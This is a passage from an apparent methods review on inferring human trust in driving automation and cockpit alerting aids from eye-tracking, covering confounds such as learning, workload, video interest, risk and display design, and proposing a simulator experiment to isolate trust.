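A mixed model, also called a multilevel model, can estimate both relationships at once. Let t be a driver's trust on one occasion and m her average trust over all occasions. The six observations above fit this equation exactly:

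checks per minute = −9 + 4m − 2(t − m)

The slope of 4 means that a driver whose average trust is one point higher than another's makes four more checks per minute, while the slope of −2 means that a driver makes two fewer checks per minute when her own trust rises by a point. The researcher can separate these slopes only if she enters m and t − m as two predictors. If she enters only the raw rating t, the mixed model blends the two slopes, and the result can be misleading in much the same way as the pooled correlation.

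With enough data, a mixed model can also estimate a separate slope for each driver. The spread of these slopes indicates how much drivers differ in the way their gaze responds to trust, which matters when assessing an individual.

### What makes drivers differ

#### Driving experience and scanning habits

Singh, Ziat and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Visual Focus in Automated Vehicles*, compared beginner and experienced drivers (20 in total) in a 17-minute simulated session that included manual driving, uneventful automated driving and automated driving with critical events. Trust rose in both groups, and drivers' glances changed between the conditions, particularly in response to critical events. Singh's master's thesis, *Behind the autonomous wheel* (2024), appears to describe the same experiment and reports that beginners and experienced drivers differed in their patterns of visual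 attention.

In the critical condition, the beginners' position in the lane varied more. Singh and colleagues suggest that beginners relied too much on the automation, but beginners may simply steer less steadily. Trust also rose in both groups, so its rise alone cannot explain why the two groups drove differently.

A study with two groups of ten drivers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, far more than the difference in trust that Körber and colleagues produced with their briefings. Experienced drivers also tend to be older, so comparing drivers by experience cannot separate the effect of experience from that of age unless the researchers match the groups by age.

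Drivers may also scan in different orders. In another study, Schnebelen et al. analysed the order in which people looked at parts of the scene while following another car at four levels of automation, from none to full. Unlicensed drivers used more sequences that kept track of speed, while experienced drivers used a more balanced mix. If a researcher counts looks at the speedometer as monitoring, unlicensed drivers could appear to distrust a car that they trust as much as anyone else.

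#### Personality and trust in other people

Tang and colleagues looked for links between personality, trust and gaze in 30 men. The men were 18 to 26 years old, had held a licence for a year and a half on average and had never used driving automation. Before driving, they filled in questionnaires about their personality, their trust in other people and their initial trust in the automated system.

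For each man, the researchers subtracted the share of fixation time spent on the instruments under full automation from the share under partial automation. This difference was almost unrelated to initial trust in the system (r = −0.03) and to trust in other people (r = −0.10). With 30 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.39 to +0.33, so the study cannot rule out a modest link that would explain the mixed results in the literature.

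The study also cannot show whether a driver's gaze changed when their trust did, because each driver rated the system only once, before using it. Gaze could also have differed between the conditions for reasons other than trust. Under partial automation, drivers had instructions to monitor the system, and its display was in a different place. Everyone also drove the fully automated condition first and the partially automated one last.

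Men who scored higher on trust in other people slowed down more when they went from manual driving to partial automation (r = 0.39, p = 0.035). Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency" and suggest that people who readily rely on others may treat the automation as a teammate. The result is fragile because the paper tests 36 correlations, between six questionnaire scores and six measures from the drives. Four are significant, and about two would be expected by chance.

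Higher scores on the trust questionnaire went with more neuroticism and with less initial trust in the automation. Psychologists would more often expect anxious people to trust others less, and people who trust others to trust a machine more readily. If the questionnaire was scored in reverse by mistake, that would explain both results, and it would mean that the drivers who seemed complacent were actually suspicious. Anyone who wants to build on the finding should first check the scoring.

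#### Time spent with automation

Drivers also differ in how quickly they get used to automation. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed groups of 10, 10 and 9 people using partial automation for four weeks. In two of the groups, distraction or hands-free driving became more likely in the last two weeks. The third group did both often from the start. Reagan and colleagues suggest that this group drove a lot in conditions where the system works well.

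Averaging all 29 drivers would give a gentle rise that matches neither pattern. A researcher who observed the third group only in the last week might also attribute their behaviour to growing trust, even though that behaviour had hardly changed. Researchers should therefore ask people how long they have had such a system, and also where and how often they use it.

None of these samples is large or varied enough to establish norms, such as how often a 45-year-old commuter usually checks the road. The studies also compared drivers who already differed in experience, neuroticism or trust, so a difference in gaze between two groups may come from anything else that distinguishes them.

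### How gaze changes with practice

People look around less as they learn where things are. In *Learning and Development of Mental Models During Interactions with Driving Automation*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues tested 52 BMW employees in a driving simulator with both partial and conditional automation. During an hour on a simulated motorway, the participants heard repeated recorded instructions to switch the automation on, change its level or return to manual driving. The researchers counted how often the driver's gaze moved between the road, the instrument cluster, the controls and a tablet before the car reached the requested state.

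The counts fell along a curve known as the power law of learning:

P = a + bN^(−c)

P is the number of gaze movements on the Nth attempt, a is the number at which P levels off, b is how many gaze movements practice can remove, and c determines how quickly practice removes them. For switching from manual driving to partial automation, Forster and colleagues estimated a = 10.41, b = 33.71 and c = 4.805. The table shows the average number of gaze movements calculated from their curves.

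| Change requested | First attempt | Second | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual to partial automation | 44 | 12 | 10 |
| Manual to conditional automation | 43 | 27 | 24 |
| Partial to conditional automation | 31 | 23 | 22 |
| Conditional to partial automation | 32 | 17 | 10 |

Most of the fall came between the first and second attempts. The main change was that drivers had found the right button, but someone who saw only the eye-tracking data might conclude that they had come to trust the system within minutes.

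Forster and colleagues did not measure monitoring while the car drove itself, so the study does not show how much practice reduces ordinary checks of the road. They also acknowledge that they did not adjust for how long each attempt took. A driver who moves her gaze once a second will make 44 movements in a 44-second attempt and 12 in a 12-second attempt, even if she scans the same way in both. The counts for conditional automation were higher partly because drivers had to wait ten seconds before they could activate it.

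The curves fit the averages very closely, but each has three adjustable parameters and is fitted to only five points. A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes. Suppose ten drivers each drop from 20 gaze movements to 10 in a single step, five of them on the second attempt, two on the third, two on the fourth and one on the fifth. Their average runs 20, 15, 13, 11, 10, which looks like gradual learning even though each driver changed all at once.

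Drivers kept learning after their gaze had largely settled. Their answers about the difference between the two kinds of automation improved up to the fifth block, and some people misunderstood it even then. A stable gaze pattern therefore does not show that a driver has finished learning about the car. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to use automation*, also report that the relationship between drivers' preferences and their performance changed over time. A correlation between trust and gaze could likewise depend on whether researchers measure it in the first session or the fifth.

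In contrast, Schnebelen et al. found no significant change in scanning sequences over seven weeks of using automation. The two results are compatible if people quickly learn to operate the system but keep their habits for watching the road. The drivers may also have adapted within the first week.

### Telling learning from trust

Learning and trust are hard to separate because they can grow at the same pace. The thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* found that both learning and trust followed the power law when drivers already knew the system's limitations. It appears to report the ten-drive study of adaptive cruise control described earlier.

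A driver's trust and her checking can be correlated over time even when trust doesn't affect checking. For example, a driver's trust after drive n might be 6 − 2/n, and she might make 8 + 6/n checks per minute. Over five drives, her trust would rise from 4 to 5.6, while her checks would fall from 14 to 9.2 per minute. Even if she checked less only because she had learned what the symbols on the display mean, the correlation between her trust and her checks would be exactly −1. Neither a personal baseline nor a repeated-measures correlation would reveal that trust wasn't the cause, because both remove differences between drivers and leave changes over time.

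As a precaution, researchers can have people practise operating the system until their gaze settles, and only then begin measuring. In Forster and colleagues' study, this took between two and five attempts, depending on the change requested. Learning the interface should mostly affect looks at the controls and display, so researchers can also report these separately from looks at the road.

A stronger test would lower trust while drivers continue to learn the interface. Researchers could have the car brake clumsily on the fourth drive for a randomly chosen half of the participants. If those drivers trust the car less and check the road more often, interface learning cannot be the reason, because they have had as much practice as the others. Researchers could also rearrange the display but leave the car's driving unchanged. Drivers would then have to relearn the interface, but their trust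 in how the car drives should stay roughly the same.

Breaks between sessions also help separate the effects of trust from those of learning. Nkusi and colleagues found that trust tended to drop back between city drives a day or two apart, while a driver's knowledge of the controls is less likely to fade in that time. If checking rises again after each break as trust falls, learning becomes a less convincing explanation. *Repeated conditionally automated driving on the road* (2023) used a suitable schedule, with 21 people driving for 50 minutes on each of three consecutive days on a German motorway.

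Where researchers cannot change the experiment, they can add drive number to the mixed model. This tests whether drivers whose trust rose more than average also reduced their checking more than average. The data from Ana, Beth and Carla could not show this, because all three drivers changed by the same amount. If their trust had risen by 0, 1 and 2 points, and their checks had fallen by 1, 2 and 3, the data would support a link with trust beyond the general effect of practice. Some doubt would remain, because people who learn faster may also come to trust the car sooner.

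### What a researcher can conclude about one person

Even with a good baseline, one driver's data vary a lot by chance. Suppose a driver looks up at random moments, 12 times a minute on average. If she looks up 12 times in one minute and 4 times in another, the difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance. With ten minutes of recording on each occasion, a fall from 12 times a minute to about 9 would be distinguishable. Researchers can therefore detect a moderate change in one driver if they have long recordings made under similar conditions.

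Researchers also need to know how an individual driver's gaze responds to changes in her trust. Suppose drivers make two fewer checks per minute, on average, for each extra point of trust, and this slope varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 1.5. About one driver in eleven would then check more as her trust rose. To find out whether a particular driver is one of them, a researcher would need to collect many trust ratings from her, including some from times when her trust fell.

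Predicting how well a driver would take over is a separate task. In *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel*, Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues (2025) trained a machine-learning model to predict drivers' reaction times in 105 takeovers by 33 people. On their measure of importance, professional driver training scored 0.215 and total time spent looking at the road scored 0.077. Experience and age also scored slightly higher than looking time. They conclude that monitoring systems should adapt to the driver rather than apply one gaze threshold to everybody.

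These results are preliminary, and the model may overstate the importance of personal characteristics. Each driver contributed about three takeovers, and the researchers do not report keeping each driver's takeovers together when they split the data into training and test sets. Among 33 people, a combination of age, training and years of experience nearly identifies a person. The model could therefore have predicted a reaction time partly by matching these characteristics to the same driver's other takeovers in the training data. In some stretches, a grey screen also hid the road at regular intervals, which limited what gaze could show about the driver's own choices.

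Tang and colleagues' data give another reason not to judge a driver's readiness from gaze alone. The men who looked at the instruments much more under partial than under full automation did not differ reliably from the other men in how much their reaction times changed (r = 0.14).

A researcher could justifiably say that a particular driver checked the road a quarter less often than last week, on the same route and with the same kind of video. If her trust ratings have repeatedly risen when she checked the road less and fallen when she checked it more, the researcher could add that her trust has probably risen. Comparing different drivers is much riskier. A fleet manager who ranked the three imaginary drivers by how often they check the road would conclude that Carla trusts the car least, although her trust ratings are the highest of the three.

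## Separating trust from workload, interest, risk and knowledge

Suppose a driver watching videos in an automated car looked up at the road 12 times a minute last week and looks up 6 times a minute now. She may trust the car more, or she may have found a better video, slept badly or learned that the car will warn her of trouble. Her glances alone cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers have to vary these influences one at a time or measure them separately.

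### Workload

Mental workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up, can make a driver seem more or less trusting than she is. A visual task, such as typing on a phone, keeps her eyes off the road, so she appears to trust the car. A mental task, such as a difficult phone call, leaves her eyes free but narrows the area she looks at. If her eyes settle on the road ahead, she appears to watch it closely even though she is thinking about the call. If the researcher also counts looks at the mirrors as monitoring, the same narrowing can make her appear to monitor less.

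Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Entropy Metrics for Mental Workload Estimation are Heterogenous*, measured this narrowing in a University of Leeds simulator. Thirty-eight people supervised a partially automated car with their hands off the wheel. During one of their two drives, they also listened to a series of digits and repeated the digit from two steps earlier. The digit task roughly doubled their ratings of mental demand, from 39 to 79 out of 100.

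The researchers divided the view into small squares and calculated how evenly each driver's fixations spread across them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of fixations in square i. Dividing H by its largest possible value gives the stationary gaze entropy, a number between 0 and 1. With four squares, a driver who looks at each equally often scores 1, and one who puts 85% of her fixations in one square and 5% in each of the others scores 0.42.

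With no car in front, the digit task reduced the average spread of gaze from about 0.47 to 0.33. The effect varied between people, from a fall of 0.29 to a rise of 0.08, and Goodridge and colleagues estimate that 92% of drivers would show a fall. A related measure, based on the order of fixations, would fall in only 66% of drivers. The spread of gaze is therefore a reasonable sign of mental load in a group, but it would be wrong for roughly one driver in twelve. It also depends on the scene, since a car in front reduced it by 0.04 even without the digit task.

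#### Pupil size

Pupils widen when people think hard. In *Using pupillometry and gaze-based metrics for understanding drivers' mental workload*, Radhakrishnan, Louw and colleagues (2023) analysed data from another Leeds experiment, covering 13 drivers who supervised a partially automated car and 13 who played a touchscreen game in a conditionally automated one. The supervising drivers' pupils were wider between the takeover request and taking control than in the ten seconds before the request. Across both groups, pupils during takeovers were wider when another car was half a second ahead than when the road was clear. Drivers also rated their workload higher when the other car was there.

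Pupil size is harder to use in a study of trust, because light affects it far more than thinking does. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite research in which mental load widened pupils by 11% at most. Pupils also change size when the eyes refocus between near and far objects. When a driver looks up from a bright tablet to a dark road, both the light and her focus distance change, so a change in her pupils at that moment is weak evidence of her workload.

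The Leeds results show this problem even without a tablet. When people supervised the car, their pupil size fluctuated more and their gaze moved over a wider area than when they drove it, although neither average pupil size nor rated workload differed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues could not determine whether the fluctuations came from changes in workload or from refocusing on different parts of the scene. They also had no pupil data from the drivers who played the game until the takeover request, because the eye tracker could not record their eyes while they looked down at the touchscreen, and a study of trust needs data from this period.

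Chen, Sawaragi and Hiraoka (2022), in *Comparing eye-tracking metrics of mental workload caused by NDRTs in semi-autonomous driving*, report that several eye measures together, including pupil size and fixation length, predicted workload level with 88.9% accuracy. They calculated this figure from resampled data, so it is too high if copies of the same observation appeared in both the training and test data. Goodridge and colleagues also point out that participants steered with a keyboard through a scene without a road or traffic.

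#### Measures that do not use the eyes

Using one gaze measure to correct another is risky. A nervous driver may look around more because she distrusts the car, so a researcher who treated the spread of her gaze purely as workload would remove part of the effect of trust. To measure workload, Radhakrishnan, Merat and Louw (2022) recorded heart activity and skin conductance instead of eye measures in *Physiological indicators of driver workload during car-following scenarios and takeovers*.

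Skin conductance has a similar drawback, however. In Radhakrishnan's doctoral thesis, *A Psychophysiological Insight into Driver State During Highly Automated Driving* (2022), it responded to discomfort in an automated car as well as to workload. Walker and colleagues used it to help predict trust. Unease may be part of distrust, so correcting for skin conductance could remove signs of distrust along with the effect of workload. A rating of mental effort is a better starting point because the question is specifically about effort.

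Researchers should check for unusually low workload as well as high workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, note that evidence is mixed on whether automation reduces workload, and that when it does, drivers may disengage from driving instead of using their spare capacity to look for hazards. A driver with too little to do may pick up her phone because she is bored, regardless of how much she trusts the car.

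### Interest

An interesting video keeps drivers' eyes on the tablet, which can look like high trust in the automation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied interest and trust in the same experiment in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*. Forty-eight drivers spent 30 minutes in a simulated automated car on a monotonous highway, with a tablet mounted in the centre of the steering wheel. Half, chosen at random, watched variety shows and the other half watched news. Ten other people had already rated the variety shows as more interesting.

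The researchers also divided the drivers by their scores on a trust questionnaire, with 24 below the average and 24 above it. The high-trust group spent more time looking at the video (p = 0.022). In the first ten minutes they also spent less time looking at the road, 253 seconds compared with 348, but this difference was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.06). Over the full half hour, the groups did not differ significantly in how long they looked at the road.

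Variety shows held drivers' attention more than news did. The paper gives the same p-value and effect size for the effects of video type and trust on viewing time, apparently by mistake. Recalculating from the test statistics gives effect sizes of about 19% for video type and 11% for trust group, each as a share of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. With 48 people, these figures are too uncertain to show which effect is larger, but they suggest that letting drivers choose their own videos could add differences in viewing time as large as those between trusting and distrustful drivers.

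The evidence for the effect of trust is also weaker, because Zhang and colleagues could randomly assign videos but not levels of trust. Some other difference between the two trust groups might explain the result.

Workload is one possible explanation for the difference in gaze. The high-trust group rated its total workload at 4.2 out of 10 and the low-trust group at 4.9, with the clearest differences in mental demand and effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distrustful drivers scanned the road more and found this tiring. But drivers who found the session tiring for other reasons may have had less attention to spare for the video, and anxious people may both trust less and report more effort. The drivers rated their workload only once, after the drive, so the data cannot show whether the distrust or the workload came first.

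The drivers had another reason to watch the road. Pictures of pedestrians appeared every 20 to 100 seconds, and the drivers had to brake within 2.1 seconds. The car did not brake for the pedestrians, so even a driver who completely trusted its steering needed to look up. This may have weakened the link between trust and looking at the road.

The paper reports smaller pupils in the high-trust group as further evidence of lower workload, but the reported F value of 0.536 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.47, not the 0.0038 given. Pupils were wider during the variety shows in the first ten minutes, possibly because the shows were more exciting or darker than the news.

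Researchers studying trust can use the same method to choose videos, but they should also match the videos' brightness. Afterwards, they should ask each driver how interesting she found her video, because the average rating from ten other people may not reflect her taste.

### Risk

When a late reaction would have worse consequences, drivers have reason to check more often even if they trust the car as much as before. This extra checking can be mistaken for low trust. But risk can also lower trust itself, and some events that increase risk show that the car is less capable than the driver thought.

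Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied 40 drivers with little or no experience of automated driving. Each person took three motorway drives of about 15 minutes in a simulator with conditional automation, and could watch YouTube on a tablet. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half of their payment depended on how well this drive went, though everyone received the full amount. Drivers rated their trust eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

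| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took control | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Video's share of looking time | 42% | 27% |

On average, trust ratings and reliance fell together, with drivers taking control more often and monitoring the car more. Trust fell by about 1.8 standard deviations, but the video's share of looking time fell by only about 0.7. Ebinger and colleagues compared averages and did not test whether the drivers whose trust fell most also increased their monitoring most.

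The experiment also does not separate risk from trust. The threat to the payment raised the stakes but gave drivers no information about the car, while the swerves were direct evidence that it drove less well. The rain did some of both, because a wet road is more dangerous and drivers may doubt that the car's sensors work in a downpour. Researchers would have to change only the payment to isolate the effect of stakes. The road tests by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues came closer to isolating it, since people looked up more often at 50 km/h than at 30 but rated their trust about the same.

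Everyone also took the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order made their result less likely, because trust and reliance usually grow with use. The argument is good for the trust ratings but weaker for gaze, since some people may have tired of watching videos by the second drive and looked at the road instead.

#### After a failure

In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

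Trust and monitoring seemed to recover at different speeds. In the early-failure group, trust dropped after the first failure, had begun to recover ten seconds after the second one ended, and kept rising over the next two ratings. Monitoring increased and then fell again without the same gradual recovery, and its level at the end of the drive did not differ significantly from its level at the beginning.

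If the difference is real, a researcher who relied on gaze would conclude too soon that trust had recovered. Drivers may return to their video once the car is back in its lane, while still doubting the car. But Ebinger and colleagues timed the trust ratings to follow each failure and averaged gaze over whole minutes that did not line up with both failures. They also had usable gaze data from only 19 people in this group. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether trust and monitoring really recovered differently.

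They also noticed that drivers had to pause the video by hand before or after reacting to a swerve, which made it harder to respond, so they recommend videos that pause automatically. Automatic pausing would be useful in a real car, but in an experiment it would alert drivers to a problem they are supposed to notice themselves.

### Knowledge and display design

A driver who understands the car's display has more reason to look at it. Researchers who count these looks as monitoring may therefore wrongly conclude that the driver distrusts the automation.

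A simulator experiment published in 2026 tested the effect of teaching on 55 people who had never used partial automation. Before driving at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, everyone received a briefing of about five minutes. One group heard only the basic instructions an owner's manual might contain. A second learned how the car's cameras detect its surroundings and why they work less well in bad weather. The third group's briefing covered similar facts but concentrated on the system's limits and the driver's duty to step in. Participants rated their trust four times on a scale from 0 to 100.

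| | Basic | Capabilities | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Trust at the start | 59 | 51 | 52 |
| Trust after the main drive | 68 | 64 | 72 |
| Median time to take over | 2.7 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

Trust rose in all three groups, and the briefings did not significantly affect how it changed. But when another vehicle cut in about 12 minutes into the drive, the people who had learned about the car's capabilities looked at the car's display for longer in total, and with longer individual looks, than either of the other groups. They also took over faster than the group that had learned about limitations, though not significantly faster than the basic group. The paper lists 21 takeover times for the limitations group, which had 20 people, so the takeover result needs checking.

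The experiment shows that teaching can change gaze without a detectable change in trust, but trust may still have differed between the groups. The group that looked most at the display also had the lowest average trust at the end, as one would expect if distrustful drivers check more. With groups of 15 and 20, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation, or roughly 18 points on this trust scale. The gaze analysis covered only 24 seconds of the drive, and the researchers did not test whether people had understood the briefings as intended.

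#### Adding a display

A new display can even reverse the expected relationship between trust and looking. In *Looking at HMI Concepts for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Hollander, Hartwich and Krems (2022) gave 50 people the same automated simulator drive three times. One drive had only an ordinary speedometer. In another, a central display showed information about the drive all the time, and in the third it showed this information only in more complex situations.

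People looked at the centre display more when it showed information, and they also trusted the car more. A researcher who counted every look at the display as a sign of distrust would have wrongly concluded that the information reduced trust. The simplest explanation is that the display gave people something to look at and also reassured them. The permanent and occasional displays differed considerably in how much information they offered, but much less in how often people looked at them or how much people trusted the car.

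To compare trust between drives, researchers should keep the display the same. They should also give every participant the same briefing, then ask a few questions to check that they understood it. If a study compares displays, researchers cannot use looks at the display to measure trust.

### Drowsiness and idle gazing

A sleepy driver looks up less often and so appears to trust the car. Drooping eyelids may also make the tracker lose more data. Zhang and colleagues kept their sessions to 30 minutes to limit fatigue. In longer studies, researchers can ask for a sleepiness rating before and after each drive and look for unusually long blinks.

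Such ratings can help rule out drowsiness. In a trial of truck platooning, in which one truck automatically follows another, drivers in the leading truck looked at the road ahead less than in ordinary driving. They did not report being sleepier, so drowsiness is an unlikely explanation.

Daydreaming creates the opposite problem, because drivers may keep their eyes on the road while their minds wander. In the experiment on teaching, people whose trust rose more during the session also reported more mind-wandering (r = 0.30). People who regularly looked back from the mirrors to the road reported less of it (r = −0.33). In a partially automated car without a video, growing trust might therefore lead to daydreaming rather than looking away from the road. The evidence is weak, because people gave both the final trust rating and the estimate of mind-wandering just after an emergency takeover, which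 could have influenced both answers.

Testing what drivers notice helps distinguish checking from idle gazing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who spent more time looking ahead detected more pedestrians, which suggests that at least some of their looking was useful. Looking time explained about 20% of the variation in detection. However, the researchers warn that frequent tests keep drivers alert and add to their workload. A few surprise events near the end of a drive would interfere less with normal looking.

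### A design that could isolate trust

Researchers could combine these precautions in one experiment. Suppose 40 people each take four 15-minute drives in a simulator with conditional automation. The car is reliable in two drives and less reliable in the other two. At each level of reliability, the driver watches a dull video on one drive and an absorbing one on the other. The order of the drives varies between people, so that practice, boredom and fatigue affect all four conditions equally.

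#### Changing reliability without changing the view

Poor driving attracts attention in itself, so the car should make mistakes only in the first ten minutes of the less reliable drives. The last five minutes should be free of mistakes and identical in all four drives, and researchers should use only the gaze data from this period. Since the driver then sees the same road and the same driving, any difference in her gaze must come from what she remembers or feels.

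Timing the test period is difficult because trust can start to recover within seconds of a failure, and monitoring may recover even faster. The period should begin soon after the last mistake, with one trust rating just before the period and another just after. Researchers can also tell drivers that each drive uses a different version of the automation, as Ebinger and colleagues did, to limit how much trust carries over from one drive to the next.

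#### Changing the video and nothing else

The dull and absorbing videos should have the same brightness and length, and the tablet should stay in the same place. The payment for safe driving, the car's display and the briefing should also be the same in every drive. Drivers rate their interest after each video. If their trust ratings differ between the videos, the videos have affected more than interest, and the researchers need to account for this.

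#### Measuring workload separately

After each drive, people rate their mental effort and sleepiness. The researchers could also record heart activity, which does not depend on where the driver looks. A short extra drive with the same car and video, plus the digit task from the Leeds experiment, would show how each person's gaze changes when only mental load increases.

#### Testing whether gaze still predicts trust

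The first analysis compares the four conditions, because the researchers chose them. With 40 people, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of reliability on checking of about 0.45 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the effect across people. Detecting a difference of the same size between reliability's effects with the two videos would require about four times as many people. The researchers should analyse checking rates on a logarithmic scale, which compares proportional changes.

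A second analysis tests whether gaze predicts trust ratings beyond what workload and interest already predict. With workload alone, the researchers could calculate a partial correlation:

r(gaze, trust, given workload) = (r_gt − r_gw × r_tw) / √((1 − r_gw²)(1 − r_tw²))

Suppose the correlation between gaze and trust (r_gt) is −0.3, that between gaze and workload (r_gw) is 0.6, and that between trust and workload (r_tw) is −0.5. Since r_gw × r_tw is also −0.3, the partial correlation between gaze and trust, controlling for workload, is zero, and workload explains the entire link between them.

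The correction removes all of workload's influence only if the researchers measure workload without error. If half of the variation in their workload ratings is random error, the correlations with workload shrink to 0.42 and −0.35. The partial correlation is then about −0.18, so gaze seems to predict trust even though workload explains the whole link.

Correcting for workload can also hide a real effect. If distrust makes a driver check the road, and checking is tiring, her workload is partly a result of her distrust. Correcting for that workload removes some of the link between trust and gaze that researchers want to measure. They should report the results with and without the correction and give more weight to the comparison between conditions.

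Finally, the researchers should test any model that predicts trust from gaze on drivers whose data they did not use to fit it.

#### What different results would mean

In the table, "checking" means the number of looks at the road per minute during the identical last five minutes.

| When the car has been less reliable | When the video is more absorbing | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust falls, checking rises | Trust and checking stay the same | Gaze follows trust and is not sensitive to interest in this task |
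| Trust falls, checking rises | Trust stays the same, checking falls | Gaze reflects both, so researchers can compare trust only between people watching similar videos |
| Trust falls, checking stays the same | Trust stays the same, checking falls | Gaze measures interest here, or the effect of trust on gaze had already faded |
| Trust stays the same, checking rises | Trust stays the same, checking falls | Drivers learned what to look for, or the ratings missed a change in trust |
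| Trust falls, checking rises | Trust rises, checking falls | The video affected trust as well, so it did not change interest alone |
| Trust and checking stay the same | Any result | The mistakes were too minor to change trust, and the experiment did not test the link |

If checking rises but workload ratings do not, workload is unlikely to explain the change. If both rise, the extra drive with the digit task shows whether mental load alone changes gaze in the same direction. The effects of load and of the car's mistakes are easier to tell apart when load narrows a driver's gaze but mistakes make her look up more often.

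#### What the design leaves open

The car's mistakes reduce trust, but they also show drivers where it is likely to fail and may frighten them. A second experiment could keep the car's driving identical and change only what drivers hear about its reliability, as Körber and colleagues did. This avoids frightening drivers, but it still gives them information. If gaze changed with trust in both experiments, trust would be a more convincing explanation than the side effects of either method.

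A simulator doesn't expose drivers to the risk of injury, and four drives are too few to show what happens after months of use. Some drivers who doubt the automation may switch it off instead of checking it more often.

Risk and trust may not be fully separable, even in principle, because Lee and See define trust in terms of situations where a person is vulnerable. A driver who reports less trust in the car in heavy rain may be answering correctly, even if she thinks it drives as well as ever. Researchers therefore need to decide whether they want to know how capable she thinks the car is or how willing she is to depend on it at that moment, and ask about each separately.

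## Measuring trust in alerting aids in cockpit and control tasks

In many cockpits and control rooms, an operator does several tasks on one screen while an automated aid monitors one of them and signals faults. The operator still has to respond to the faults, but she can look away from the aided task, and her other tasks give her a reason to. This setting therefore meets two of the conditions for measuring trust from gaze without needing a video.

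Alerting aids make mistakes because their sensor readings are noisy. As Sato (2020) explains in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, an aid that needs a lot of evidence before it gives a warning will miss some faults, while one that needs little will give false alarms. These errors should affect gaze differently, because an operator who expects misses has reason to check the raw data while the aid is silent, and one who expects false alarms has reason to check it after each warning.

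Operators can also switch an aid off. Sato describes a crash in Alaska in which the pilot had switched off the terrain warning system.

### NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Much of this research uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that puts simplified versions of a pilot's tasks in separate panels on one screen. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, describe an experiment in which 40 students did three of these tasks at once, in two trials of 20 minutes each:

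- In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square.
- In the communication task, they listened to radio messages and changed a radio's frequency with the mouse.
- In the system monitoring task, they watched four gauges. A pointer at the top or bottom of a gauge meant a fault, and they pressed that gauge's key to correct it.

An aid helped with the gauges by showing a green light above them when everything was normal and a red light to warn of a fault. In each trial the aid gave 40 warnings, of which 28 were correct and 12 were false alarms, so the researchers describe it as 70% reliable.

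The Battery's separate panels make gaze easier to interpret than it is on the road. A windshield shows traffic, scenery and how the car is driving, so a driver may look at it for many reasons. In the Battery, a participant looking at the gauges is looking at the aided task. The panels also stay in place and are large enough that a tracking error of half a degree rarely matters.

Looks at the panel are still somewhat ambiguous because it holds both the lights and the gauges. The operator may be checking the raw data or only glancing at the aid's light. She also has to look at the gauges after each warning to find the faulty one, however much she trusts the aid. With 40 warnings in 20 minutes, this happens twice a minute. If each look takes 3 seconds, she spends a tenth of her time on looks that show little about her trust.

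Researchers could reduce this problem by analysing the periods of green light separately. This aid gave false alarms but never missed a fault, so an operator who knew this could ignore the gauges until the light turned red. An operator who kept checking them under a green light either doubted the aid or had not yet learned how it failed.

The Battery is weaker on the third condition, that participants have something to lose. The students took part for course credit, so missing a fault probably mattered little to them.

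### Trust in what the aid can do

Researchers who use the Battery often ask about three kinds of trust, which come from Lee and See. Performance-based trust is belief in what the aid can do, such as catching faults. Process-based trust concerns how the aid works, and purpose-based trust what its designers meant it to do.

Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three of their experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*. People with higher performance-based trust looked at the aided task less, but the researchers found no such relationship for process-based or purpose-based trust.

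This pattern fits the checking model, in which trust affects looking only through the operator's belief about how often the automation will fail. An operator who doesn't know how the aid detects faults may still not check the gauges because the aid keeps catching the faults. The result could also help explain why the studies in Lee and Gutzwiller's review disagree, since a general trust questionnaire may mix questions that relate to gaze with others that don't.

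It is less certain that the three kinds of trust differ in this respect. Suppose each experiment had 40 participants. A combined correlation of −0.3 would then have a 95% confidence interval from −0.46 to −0.12, and one of −0.15 would have an interval from −0.32 to +0.03. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the two overlap so much that the true correlations could be equal. To show that gaze reflects performance-based trust in particular, researchers would have to test the difference between the correlations.

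#### The effect of a harder task

Workload complicates the relationship between gaze and trust. Sato (2020) describes earlier experiments with the Battery in which a harder tracking task made people look at the aided task less and trust the aid less. The suggested explanation is that people with little attention to spare saw less of what the aid did and so judged it less accurately.

Sato told some participants to put tracking first and others to do equally well on every task. The second group reported lower performance-based trust, which Sato takes as evidence that priorities change the effect of load.

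In those earlier experiments, load affected how much people looked and how much they trusted in the same direction. If load were the main influence, people who looked less would also trust less, but the combined analysis found that they trusted more. Differences in load therefore probably don't explain the negative correlation, and may even have made it look weaker than it is.

#### Three sessions with the same aid

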